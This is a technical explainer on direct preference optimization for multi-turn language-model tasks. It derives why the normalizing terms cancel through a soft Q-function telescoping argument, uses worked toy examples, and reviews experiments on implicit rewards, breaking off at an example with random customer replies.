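# Correcting the multi-turn DPO loss: occupancy constraints, length normalization and soft Q-functions

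## Background: DPO, multi-turn tasks and the term that must cancel

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. A person or an automatic grader marks the better of two replies to the same prompt, and training makes that reply more probable relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method for one prompt and one reply. Developers have since used it on whole conversations and on agent runs, where a model acts, reads what a user or a tool sends back, and acts again. Several papers from 2024 onward argue that the derivation fails in these settings because a normalizing term that cancels with one reply does not cancel with several. The proposed corrections constrain how often the model visits each situation instead of how it acts there, divide a trajectory's score by its length, or rebuild the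 loss from soft Q-functions, which measure future reward net of a penalty. Judging these corrections requires knowing exactly why the term cancels in the single-reply case.

### One prompt, one reply

The data for DPO are preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l (w and l for "win" and "lose"). Learning from them takes an assumption about where preferences come from, and DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model: every reply has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the chance that a judge prefers y_1 to y_2 is

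P(y_1 over y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds, and a lead of one unit gives 73%. Only the difference counts: add ten to both rewards and the odds stay where they were.

Reward alone is a poor training target, because a model that chases it can drift into text for which the reward estimate is unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Rafailov and colleagues therefore keep a penalty from earlier work. It ties the model to a reference policy π_ref, a fixed model that is usually the fine-tuned starting point. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that gives each possible action a probability.) The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref), or policy KL. It is the average, over replies drawn from π, of the log-ratio log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and it equals zero only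 when the two policies agree. For each prompt the aim is to

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π,

where β > 0 sets the price of departing from the reference.

The older route to this goal fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that this route must hold in memory at once, with fresh text to generate at every gradient step. DPO avoids the expense by solving the problem on paper. Define

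Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the partition function, the number that makes the probabilities π⋆(y|x) sum to one. Taking logarithms in the definition of π⋆ and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Now put this expression in place of r in the objective. The π_ref terms cancel, and what remains is

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π⋆).

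The term β log Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π = π⋆ and positive otherwise. So π⋆ is the optimal policy, and its score is β log Z(x).

The rearranged formula expresses the unknown reward through the optimal policy, which is almost what one wants for training. The obstacle is Z(x), a sum over every reply the model could possibly write, which is far too expensive to compute for language. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only a difference of rewards, and both replies answer the same prompt:

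r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log[π⋆(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π⋆(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] + β log Z(x) − β log Z(x).

The two copies of β log Z(x) cancel. Writing π_θ, the model in training, for π⋆ and choosing its parameters to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible gives the DPO loss:

L = −E log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Suppose only two replies are possible, with rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy picks each half the time, and β = 1. Then Z = (e + 1)/2 ≈ 1.859 and log Z ≈ 0.620. The optimal policy picks the better reply with probability e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.731, so its log-ratios are log(0.731/0.5) ≈ 0.380 for the better reply and log(0.269/0.5) ≈ −0.620 for the worse one. Each log-ratio equals the reward minus log Z, so log Z cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the difference is still exactly 1.

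Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy. Dropping Z(x) therefore changes neither, provided the difference between the log-ratio and the reward is the same for both members of the pair.

### Several turns

In a multi-turn task, a model makes several choices in sequence and receives outside input between them. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) trains models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. It treats the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The first state s_1 is the prompt x. At turn t the model reads the state s_t and produces an action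 a_t with probability π(a_t|s_t). The environment returns an observation o_t, and the next state is (s_t, a_t, o_t). Each state is therefore a history state, which contains everything said and observed so far. A trajectory τ = (x, a_1, o_1, …, a_T) is a complete run of T turns. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes customer conversations in the same way, with the customer's messages as the environment's output.

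When states are defined as histories, no state recurs, and once two conversations differ by a word, they never share a state again. Trajectories that start from the same prompt therefore form a tree, which *TreeHCA* (2026) uses to train tool-using agents.

The model's actions are the tokens it generates, including any reasoning it writes before a tool call or a message. The prompt, the user's messages, the tool output and the environment's text come from outside. Both kinds of token sit in one transcript, so the training code has to mask the outside ones to keep them out of the loss. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes only action tokens in the loss. *DiaTool-DPO* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which trains assistants to ask for missing details before calling a tool, masks the user's turns, which differ between the preferred and rejected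 dialogues everywhere after the opening query. Xiong and colleagues point to earlier work that instead fed the whole transcript into the single-reply loss, as if the model had also written the tool's output.

Masking is exact here and involves no approximation. The probability of a trajectory, given its prompt, is a product of the model's choices and the environment's responses:

P(τ) = π(a_1|s_1) · P(o_1|s_1, a_1) · π(a_2|s_2) · P(o_2|s_2, a_2) · … · π(a_T|s_T).

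The environment responds to a given history and action with the same probabilities whichever policy produced them. Its factors therefore cancel in the ratio between the trained model and the reference:

log[P_θ(τ)/P_ref(τ)] = Σ_t ℓ_t, where ℓ_t = log[π_θ(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)].

Rewards can arrive at every turn or only at the end. In Xiong and colleagues' simplest case, a trajectory earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not. The return R(τ) is the sum of the rewards, with later ones multiplied by powers of a discount factor γ if one is used. The Bradley–Terry model still applies, with R(τ) in place of r(x, y). The trajectories can differ in length, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write the model for a winner of N steps and a loser of M. The penalty becomes the expected sum of the policy KLs at the states the model visits, which equals the expected sum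 of the ℓ_t.

### Trajectory-level DPO

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, brought DPO to agents of this kind with a procedure they call ETO, for exploration-based trajectory optimization. They fine-tune a model on expert trajectories and let it attempt every training task once. Each attempt is then one half of a pair, with the expert's trajectory as the other half and the higher final reward deciding the winner. Their tasks are shopping on a simulated website, running simulated science experiments and doing household chores in a text world. The expert runs average 4.9, 14.4 and 10.1 turns respectively. In the notation above, the loss is

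L = −E log σ( β Σ_t ℓ_t(τ_w) − β Σ_t ℓ_t(τ_l) ),

with each sum running, unweighted, over all the model's turns in that trajectory.

Song and colleagues adopted this loss without a multi-turn derivation. They treat the entire trajectory as one long reply to the task instruction u, so the closed-form solution has a single partition function Z(u), a sum over trajectories, which cancels because both trajectories start from u. This is the 2023 argument applied to a longer y. The argument includes no analysis of states, turns, or the consequences of the environment having written part of the "reply". Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, object that ETO "lacks a formal theoretical guarantee". The loss nevertheless remains in use. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, derive it the same way, with one Z(q) per query, as the starting point for their own method.

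Truong and colleagues do criticize it, but for a different reason. Every action in a trajectory receives the same supervision regardless of what it contributed, so training makes a sensible move in a failed run less likely, along with the mistake that caused the failure. This credit assignment problem is easy to confuse with the complaint about the normalizing terms, but it would remain even if those terms cancelled perfectly.

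### The complaint

The objection to the normalizer comes from Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, who propose a replacement loss called DMPO. They write the optimal policy one state at a time. With the 1/β that their printed formula leaves out, it reads

π⋆(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s).

The partition function now depends on the state, which, they write, "precludes its cancellation under the policy constraint in the multi-turn setting". Their argument is about that short. Spelled out, it would run as follows. Rearranging the formula gives r(s_t, a_t) = β ℓ_t + β log Z(s_t) at every turn. Adding up the turns, without discounting, gives

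R(τ) = β Σ_t ℓ_t + β Σ_t log Z(s_t).

Subtracting the rejected trajectory's return from the preferred one's cancels log Z(s_1), because both trajectories start from the same prompt. It also cancels the log Z term for any later state they share. Once the trajectories diverge, they share no more states, so each keeps its own log Z terms from there on. Nobody can compute these terms, and trajectory-level DPO leaves them out.

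Shi and colleagues also object that the term does not cancel when trajectories differ in length. To remove its dependence on state, they penalize changes in the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state-action pair, so that one constant Z serves for all states. But that constant enters once per turn. A preferred trajectory of T_w turns collects T_w copies of β log Z and a rejected one of T_l turns collects T_l copies, which leaves β(T_w − T_l) log Z, again without discounting. Lengths usually differ in practice. In Jung and colleagues' data, preferred dialogues average 4.11 turns and rejected ones 2.80 where the assistant should ask for more information, but 1.00 and 2.33 where it should decline because no suitable tool exists. Any leftover term would therefore favour the preferred dialogues in one of these cases and the rejected dialogues in the other.

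Later papers mostly treated these objections as established. Ma and colleagues repeat both, and Jung and colleagues repeat the one about length. In their review of earlier work in *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) mention mismatched lengths as a known defect of plain DPO and credit DMPO. The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues had reached the summed loss in a different way, through soft Q-functions.

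### A task small enough to work by hand

An invented two-turn task illustrates the dispute numerically. At turn one, the model picks A or B. If it picks B, the conversation ends with reward 0. If it picks A, the user sends a fixed reply and the model picks again, earning 1 for A and 0 for B. The task therefore has three possible trajectories. The reference policy is uniform at both turns, β = 1, and there is no discounting.

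| Trajectory | Turns | Return | Probability under the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A, then B | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| A, then A | 2 | 1 | 1/4 |

Turn two is the two-reply example from before, so the one-step formula gives log Z ≈ 0.620. At turn one, neither action has an immediate reward, so the same formula gives Z = 1 and log Z = 0.

In the first pair, "A, then A" beats "A, then B". Both trajectories pass through the same two states, so every normalizer cancels. The optimal policy chooses A at turn two with probability 0.731.

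The pair in which "A, then A" beats "B" is different. The winner passes through both states and the loser through only one, so the complaint predicts a leftover of 0.620. The returns differ by 1. Trajectory-level DPO accordingly fits a gap of 1 between the summed log-ratios, whereas on Shi and colleagues' reasoning the right gap would be 1 − 0.620 = 0.380. (The length complaint has its counterpart here too: with the same constant c at every turn, the winner carries 2c and the loser c.)

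These two targets imply different behaviour at turn one. If the model chooses A at turn one with probability p and already plays turn two optimally, the gap between the summed log-ratios is 0.380 + log[p/(1 − p)]. A gap of 0.380 therefore gives p = 0.5, the same as the reference policy, while a gap of 1 gives p ≈ 0.65. At most one of these values of p can maximize expected reward minus the KL penalty over the whole conversation.

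## The soft Q-function derivation: why the value terms cancel

The optimum is p ≈ 0.65, which is also what trajectory-level DPO gives. The formula behind the complaint treats every turn as the last, rating an action by its immediate reward and ignoring the state it leads to. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) starts instead from the policy that is optimal over the whole sequence. That policy also has a normalizing term at every state, but every term after the first appears twice in the sum with opposite signs, so these terms cancel.

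### The optimal policy over several turns

Assume for now that the environment is deterministic, so that a given history and action always lead to the same next state. The soft value V(s) is the most that any policy can achieve from state s onward, counting reward minus β times the policy KL at each state. The soft Q-function Q(s, a) is the same quantity once the model has chosen action a in s. If s′ is the state that follows, then

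Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′),

with V = 0 once the trajectory has ended. This is the soft Bellman equation.

Given Q, choosing the action probabilities at s is the single-reply problem again, with Q(s, a) in the place of r(x, y), so the earlier solution carries over. The best policy is π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)/Z(s), with Z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β), and its score is β log Z(s). But the best score from s is V(s) by definition. Hence V(s) = β log Z(s), and

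π⋆(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

At the final turn, Q equals the immediate reward, so one can work backward from there to find V and Q at every state.

Rafailov and colleagues write the optimal policy as exp((Q − V)/β), without π_ref in front, because they include β log π_ref(a|s) in Q. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses the form above. The policy and V are the same in both.

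Taking logarithms gives βℓ = Q(s, a) − V(s), where ℓ is the optimal policy's log-ratio for a. Replacing Q with r(s, a) + V(s′) and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = βℓ + V(s) − V(s′).

Shi and colleagues use the per-turn formula r(s, a) = βℓ + β log Z(s), where Z includes only the immediate reward. Unlike the soft Q-function formula, it has no term for the value of the next state, V(s′). The two formulas agree at the last turn, where V(s′) = 0. At earlier turns, Shi and colleagues' formula describes a model that optimizes each turn separately.

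### Adding up the turns

For a trajectory of three turns, the formula gives

r_1 = βℓ_1 + V(s_1) − V(s_2),

r_2 = βℓ_2 + V(s_2) − V(s_3),

r_3 = βℓ_3 + V(s_3) − 0.

In the sum, V(s_2) and V(s_3) each occur once with a plus and once with a minus. Such a sum is said to telescope. For any number of turns, what remains is

R(τ) = β Σ_t ℓ_t + V(s_1).

The preferred and the rejected trajectory start from the same prompt, so V(s_1) cancels when one return is subtracted from the other:

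R(τ_w) − R(τ_l) = β Σ_t ℓ_t(τ_w) − β Σ_t ℓ_t(τ_l).

This is the expression inside the trajectory-level DPO loss. The derivation is exact and holds for any number of turns. A ten-turn run and a two-turn run both reduce to their log-ratios plus the same V(s_1), so subtracting one from the other cancels V(s_1) even though the lengths differ. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a compact version of the same derivation.

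The value terms cancel only if both trajectories begin in the same state and run to their end. A fragment cut from the middle of a run keeps −V of the state where the cut falls, and these terms generally differ between two fragments, so they don't cancel. The environment must also be deterministic, because random replies leave a remainder in the telescoping sum.

The trajectories can come from any policy. In *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) proved a similar telescoping identity for "any action sequence", with a bonus for randomness (entropy) instead of the penalty against a reference policy. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a follow-up method, Trust-PCL, extended the idea to relative entropy, the KL penalty used here. Song and colleagues' pairs, each consisting of an expert's run and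 the model's own attempt, are therefore valid data for the loss.

So far the argument leads from the optimal policy to the returns. Training needs the reverse: a policy that reproduces all the differences in return should be optimal. (The following proof does not come from a source.) Suppose that β Σ_t ℓ_t equals R(τ) − c, with the same constant c, for every complete trajectory from a prompt. In a deterministic environment, the policy then gives each trajectory the probability

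P_ref(τ) exp((R(τ) − c)/β).

These probabilities must sum to one, so c can take only one value. The optimal policy satisfies the same formula with c = V(s_1). The two policies therefore give every trajectory the same probability, and they agree at every state they can reach.

The proof also justifies Song and colleagues' shortcut of treating a whole trajectory as one long reply. Their single partition function is Z(u) = Σ_τ P_ref(τ) exp(R(τ)/β), and because the trajectory probabilities sum to one, V(s_1) = β log Z(u). In a deterministic environment, their derivation and the turn-by-turn one give the same policy.

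### The small task solved

In the two-turn task, the state at turn two is worth V = log((1 + e)/2) ≈ 0.620, as before, since no turn follows it. At turn one neither action has an immediate reward, but A leads to the state worth 0.620. So Q(A) = 0.620 and Q(B) = 0, and

V(s_1) = log(½ e^0.620 + ½ e^0) ≈ 0.357.

The optimal policy picks A at turn one with probability ½ exp(0.620 − 0.357) ≈ 0.650.

| Trajectory | Return | Log-ratio at turn one | Log-ratio at turn two | Sum | Sum + V(s_1) |
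|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 1 | 0.263 | 0.380 | 0.643 | 1 |
| A, then B | 0 | 0.263 | −0.620 | −0.357 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −0.357 | none | −0.357 | 0 |

The sums for "A, then A" and "B" differ by 0.643 + 0.357 = 1, exactly the difference in reward, although one run has two turns and the other has one. "A, then B" and "B" also differ in length, but they have equal returns and equal sums. The supposed leftover of 0.620 does appear at turn two, as +V(s_2), but it is canceled by the −V(s_2) at turn one, which the complaint omits.

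Subtracting 0.620 from the target would make the policy worse. It would give p = 0.5, and a policy that chooses A half the time at turn one and plays turn two optimally scores 0.5 × 0.620 = 0.310 in reward minus penalty, compared with 0.357 for the policy with p ≈ 0.65.

### From tokens to turns

Rafailov and colleagues modeled a single reply token by token. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. They named multi-turn conversations and agents as promising extensions but left them to later work. This section derives the extension in three steps.

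We define the transition after the last token of a message to append both that token and the whole reply from the user or tool. The reply's tokens are then part of the transition, not actions, so they contribute no log-ratios. The value terms telescope across the reply because the state after it is the next state s′ for the message's last token.

Next, compare log-ratios. The probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. This holds for the trained model and for the reference policy, so

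log[π_θ(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] = Σ_k log[π_θ(y_k|s_t, y_1 … y_{k−1})/π_ref(y_k|s_t, y_1 … y_{k−1})],

where y_1, y_2, … are the tokens of message a_t. Summing over turns gives the same number as summing over all the model's tokens. The token-level loss and the turn-level loss are thus the same function of the model's parameters, with the same gradient.

The token-level and message-level objectives also match. If the last token of a message carries the whole reward for the turn, the returns are equal. Averaging the equation above over messages drawn from the policy shows that the expected KL penalties are equal too. The soft value at the start of a turn is therefore the same whether the actions are tokens or messages, so changing the unit of action does not fix or break undiscounted trajectory-level DPO.

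### Discounting

Suppose a discount factor γ applies to rewards and penalties alike, so that the objective is the expected sum of γ^(t−1)(r_t − β KL_t). The Bellman equation becomes Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′), and the formula for the reward becomes

r(s_t, a_t) = βℓ_t + V(s_t) − γV(s_{t+1}).

Multiply this by γ^(t−1). The value terms are now γ^(t−1)V(s_t) − γ^t V(s_{t+1}), and the second of them cancels the first term of the next turn. The discounted return is

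Σ_t γ^(t−1) r_t = β Σ_t γ^(t−1) ℓ_t + V(s_1),

and the loss is

L = −E log σ( β Σ_t γ^(t−1) ℓ_t(τ_w) − β Σ_t γ^(t−1) ℓ_t(τ_l) ).

The loss multiplies each turn's log-ratio by the discount weight for its position, using the same weights in both trajectories, and is otherwise unchanged. The weight is γ^t when turns are numbered from zero. If they are numbered from one, γ^t only adds a constant factor γ, which β can absorb. Discounting per token instead of per turn does change the loss, because it shrinks the weight of a turn that follows long messages.

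The weights come from discounting the penalty. If only the reward is discounted, we can treat γ^(t−1)r_t as the reward at turn t and solve the undiscounted problem. The unweighted loss is then exact, even though the preferences follow the discounted return.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, had reached a loss with the same weights from a different assumption about preferences. They assume that people compare behaviour by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available, rather than by reward. In their example, a task rewards only reaching a goal, so two fragments that never reach it earn the same reward, but a person would prefer one that moves towards the goal to one that moves away. Their model scores a fragment by the discounted sum of Q − V. Over a complete trajectory in a deterministic environment, that sum equals the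 discounted return minus V(s_1), so the two assumptions predict the same preferences between complete runs from the same prompt, but not between fragments. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes both models and adopts Hejna and colleagues' loss with its γ^t weights.

The value terms still cancel if the penalty coefficient is any fixed function β(s) of the state. The same steps give r(s, a) = β(s)ℓ + V(s) − V(s′), and the value terms telescope as before. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) gives each token its own coefficient and states in a footnote that the partition functions then "generally do not cancel". It makes the same mistake as the 2024 complaint by starting from the one-step optimum, which has only the immediate reward in the exponent. Its loss also multiplies each token's log-ratio by a number inversely proportional to that token's penalty coefficient,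 whereas the multiplier in the derivation is the coefficient itself.

A remainder does appear when the coefficient b(s, a) depends on the chosen action. Maximizing E[Q − bℓ] at a state, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives bℓ = Q − b − m, where m is the same for all actions. Averaging over the optimal policy shows that m = V − E[b], so that

b(s, a)ℓ = Q(s, a) − V(s) − (b(s, a) − E[b]).

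The bracket differs from action to action and does not telescope. Zhang and colleagues derive a term of this kind for their own weighted loss, which trains models that describe images, and interpret it as a cost of exploration. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the log-ratios in each sentence by a quality score GPT-4 gave that sentence, and justifies this as an adjustment of β. Because the score depends on what the model wrote, the adjustment changes the objective rather than just setting a different penalty for each position.

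### What a log-ratio measures

In an optimal policy, each log-ratio satisfies βℓ = Q(s, a) − V(s), so βℓ is the optimal advantage, which measures how good the action is compared with the value of the state in which the model took it. Researchers also call βℓ the implicit reward, since DPO uses it in place of a reward model's output, but it seldom equals the actual reward. In the small task, choosing A at turn one earns nothing but has an implicit reward of 0.263, because it leads to a state in which the model can earn something.

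The precise relation is reward shaping. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Rafailov and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng and others that this change preserves the optimal policy. It also preserves preferences between trajectories if Φ is zero at the end, since the added terms telescope to −Φ(s_1) for both. DPO's implicit reward is the true reward shaped with Φ = V. Every reward function therefore has a shaped version that is a log-ratio, with the same optimal policy and the same preferences, so DPO loses nothing by representing rewards this way. Rafailov and colleagues conclude from this that DPO can learn the optimal policy for "any per-token reward function".

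They also prove that reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. If two reward functions differ, one can work backward from the ends of the tree of possible texts to a step where they differ but all later rewards agree. V(s′) is the same for both there, so Q = r + V(s′) must differ. Conversely, any Q-function determines V, and then r = Q − V(s′). The proof assumes fixed π_ref and β, deterministic transitions and a value of zero at the end. It also requires that no state recur, which holds for text that only grows. Earlier results of this type needed a discount factor below one.

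The paper concludes from this that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. The logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its token probabilities, serve as Q in the convention that includes β log π_ref. This is a weaker claim than it sounds, because it is equally true of an untrained network. The correspondence also doesn't identify a unique reward for a trained model, since adding the same number to all the logits at one state changes Q and the reward but leaves every probability the same.

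The advantage view explains why DPO training often makes the preferred replies less likely, which had puzzled practitioners. The average of βℓ over actions drawn from the reference policy equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred replies, and the average log-ratio of those replies then has to fall. Rafailov and colleagues observed this in a summarization model. After such fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both declined while the gap between them grew. Without this fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of the preferred summaries stayed above zero.

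### Why whole-trajectory preferences cannot assign credit

Comparing two complete trajectories gives information about their total rewards, but many allocations of reward among turns produce the same totals. In the small task, the reward is 1 for choosing A at turn two. Suppose instead that the model earns 1 for A at turn one, then 0 for A or −1 for B at turn two. "A, then A" still totals 1 and the other two trajectories still total 0, so comparisons between complete trajectories cannot distinguish the two reward functions, even though only the second rewards A at turn one. The two differ by shaping, with Φ = 1 at the second state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that comparisons of expected return depend only on mean rewards, so if rewards are random, the rest of their distribution is also ambiguous.

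The optimal log-ratios are the same under both reward functions, so perfect data about every trajectory would determine them. Real data cover a sliver of the tree. Suppose the only pair available is "A, then A" over "B", and training matches the gap of 1 exactly. With p and q for the probabilities of A at turns one and two, the condition is

log[2pq/(1 − p)] = 1.

The optimal values p ≈ 0.650 and q ≈ 0.731 satisfy it. So do p ≈ 0.731 and q = 0.5, which give the same loss but put all the credit on the first move and leave the second as it was in the reference policy. Also comparing "A, then A" with "A, then B" would rule out the second solution, because those runs share their first move and a gap of 1 between them forces q ≈ 0.731. Separating the turns therefore requires pairs that branch at different points, which one comparison of unrelated runs per prompt does not provide.

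Hejna and colleagues describe the same difficulty for their loss. They write it as a logistic regression in which each comparison constrains one weighted sum of log-probabilities, and note that many policies can reach the same minimum, including some that give high probability to actions absent from the data. Which of these policies training finds depends on the network, its starting point and what it has learned from other prompts. The telescoping argument therefore doesn't resolve Truong and colleagues' complaint about uniform supervision, because even though DPO has the right optimum, a finite set of whole-trajectory comparisons may not determine which moves to encourage.

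### Experiments on implicit rewards

Rafailov and colleagues tested the token-level reading on Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, which they trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. One experiment concerned search. Suppose a program looks for the continuation that maximizes the summed rewards and β log π_ref terms, plus the soft value of the state where the search stops. By the formula for r, this total equals V at the start plus β times the summed log-probabilities under the optimal policy. Searching a DPO-trained model for its most likely text should therefore work like searching with a reward model and a separate value model.

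To check this, they used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step, on 256 held-out posts. GPT-4 compared each summary with the one people had preferred in the dataset. Across three values of β, five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over a single beam. With more beams, summaries grew much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. The researchers take the decline as a sign of over-optimizing a learned reward, which fits their theory. The experiment is a weak test of the theory, since beam search can also improve the output of other language models.

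"From r to Q*" supports its claim about credit assignment with examples. One takes a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changes two details: the offer of $38,000 becomes $250,000, and the entry-level job becomes a management position. When each token is coloured by its implicit reward, the altered tokens stand out in both places and the rest change little, so the first error does not distort the scores of later tokens. Two further examples, with a false "busted knee" and a false "iPhone", show the same pattern. The paper describes these results as qualitative and calls for larger studies.

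Later work on single examples has mixed results. In *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), a DPO-trained model gave nearly uniform rewards across the tokens of a pair of replies. It gave lower rewards to several wrong tokens but missed subtler differences. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) swapped some tokens and compared the probabilities that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, without further training, assigned to each token with and without a user's profile in the prompt. The largest differences fell on the swapped tokens. Since changing the prompt alone can produce localized scores, a coloured example is weak evidence that preference training has solved credit assignment.

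If the only reward comes at the end, the sum of the log-ratios up to an intermediate point equals the soft value there minus V(s_1), all divided by β. The theory therefore predicts that a half-finished reply already has a meaningful score. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained seven models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on a set of 80,000 preference pairs, with a tenth held out, and tested whether they could identify the better of two replies from the first half of each. Models trained with a DPO-style loss were right 74–80% of the time, compared with 48–60% for ordinary reward models, which learn only from a score at the final token.

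On complete replies the order reversed, and the ordinary models scored 84–94% against 78–84% for the DPO-style models. Nikulkov also trained reward models to predict their own final score at every token. At 32 billion parameters, these reached 88.9% on half replies, against 78.3% for DPO. The implicit rewards thus carry information about unfinished text, though at that size training directly on intermediate positions extracts more of it.

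Finding a specific mistake is harder. ProcessBench tests whether a model can locate the faulty step in a worked solution to a mathematics problem, and is scored by F1 out of 100. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, argue that training on whole sequences leaves local credit "weakly identified". They sampled five solutions per problem, paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, and trained one model with DPO. They trained another using the same log-ratios, but pushed the running score of every partial solution towards the final outcome. With Qwen3-0.6B as the base model, DPO scored 27.8 and the alternative 39.1. With Qwen3-8B, the scores were 42.4 and 45.6.

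The two methods were much closer at picking the best of several complete solutions, with accuracies of 26.3% and 28.1% for the smaller model and 46.7% and 46.8% for the larger. This is what we would expect if training determines totals better than their parts. But some of the gap on ProcessBench may come from a change of format, because its solutions are formatted differently from the training data, while the complete solutions came from the model that supplied that data.

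Nikulkov found a smaller gap on the same benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B, where DPO scored 43.2 and the method that trains on every token scored 44.9. A much larger model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3. Model size explains part of that difference, but the result suggests how much step labels can add to knowing the outcome.

The scores also shift during training. In the *Se-DPO* experiments, Zhao and colleagues ranked tokens by the size of their implicit reward and found only a 56% overlap between the top tokens early and late in DPO training. Rough rankings can still be useful. Yang and colleagues scored tokens with a small DPO-trained model, then trained larger models on only the 30% with the most extreme scores, the highest in preferred replies and the lowest in rejected ones. Those models outperformed competing methods on three public benchmarks.

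## Random replies from users and tools

A customer can answer the same message in many ways, and a search tool can return different pages on different days. The soft Bellman equation then needs an average over the possible next states:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)].

The model chooses its message before the reply arrives, so its best choice depends only on the average value of the possible next states. But a recorded trajectory passes through one particular next state, whose value can differ from that average, so the value terms no longer cancel exactly. Xiong and colleagues worked out the remainder while deriving their own loss, M-DPO (multi-turn DPO).

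### The luck term

The optimal log-ratio still satisfies βℓ = Q(s, a) − V(s). With the new Q, the reward at turn t is

r_t = βℓ_t + V(s_t) − E[V(s_{t+1})],

where the average runs over the possible replies to a_t in state s_t. Adding and subtracting V(s_{t+1}) gives

r_t = βℓ_t + (V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1})) + (V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})]).

Over a whole trajectory the first bracket telescopes to V(s_1), as in the deterministic case. The second bracket stays:

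R(τ) = V(s_1) + β Σ_t ℓ_t + Σ_t (V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})]).

Each term in the last sum is the value of the state the reply led to, minus the value the model could expect when it sent its message. This difference is the luck of the reply, and it averages zero over the replies to any given message. V(s_1) cancels between two trajectories from the same prompt, but the luck generally does not. With a discount factor γ, the luck of the reply at turn t is weighted by γ^t.

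Xiong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.9, the total is no larger than four times the square root of the summed variances of V(s_{t+1}). Only variation in value counts, so a user who could phrase the same answer in twenty ways adds no luck if the model can do equally well after each phrasing. Luck from before two trajectories branch cancels, because both contain the same replies up to that point.

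Unless the code draws random numbers or queries a live website, a Python interpreter prints the same output whenever it runs the same code after the same history, so the luck term is zero. M-DPO is trajectory-level DPO with the outside tokens masked, and Xiong and colleagues restrict it to this deterministic case. They warn that the loss "is biased and cannot lead to the optimal policy" when a person or another language model writes the replies. The loss printed in the paper also has its sign reversed, so minimizing it as written would make the rejected trajectory more likely.

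### A safe offer and a gamble

An invented task illustrates the size of the bias. A sales assistant can make a standard offer, worth 6, which the customer always accepts, or a bold offer, which is worth 10 if the customer accepts and 0 otherwise. The customer accepts the bold offer with probability 0.55. A fixed closing message then ends the conversation and earns the reward. The reference policy makes each offer half the time, and β = 1.

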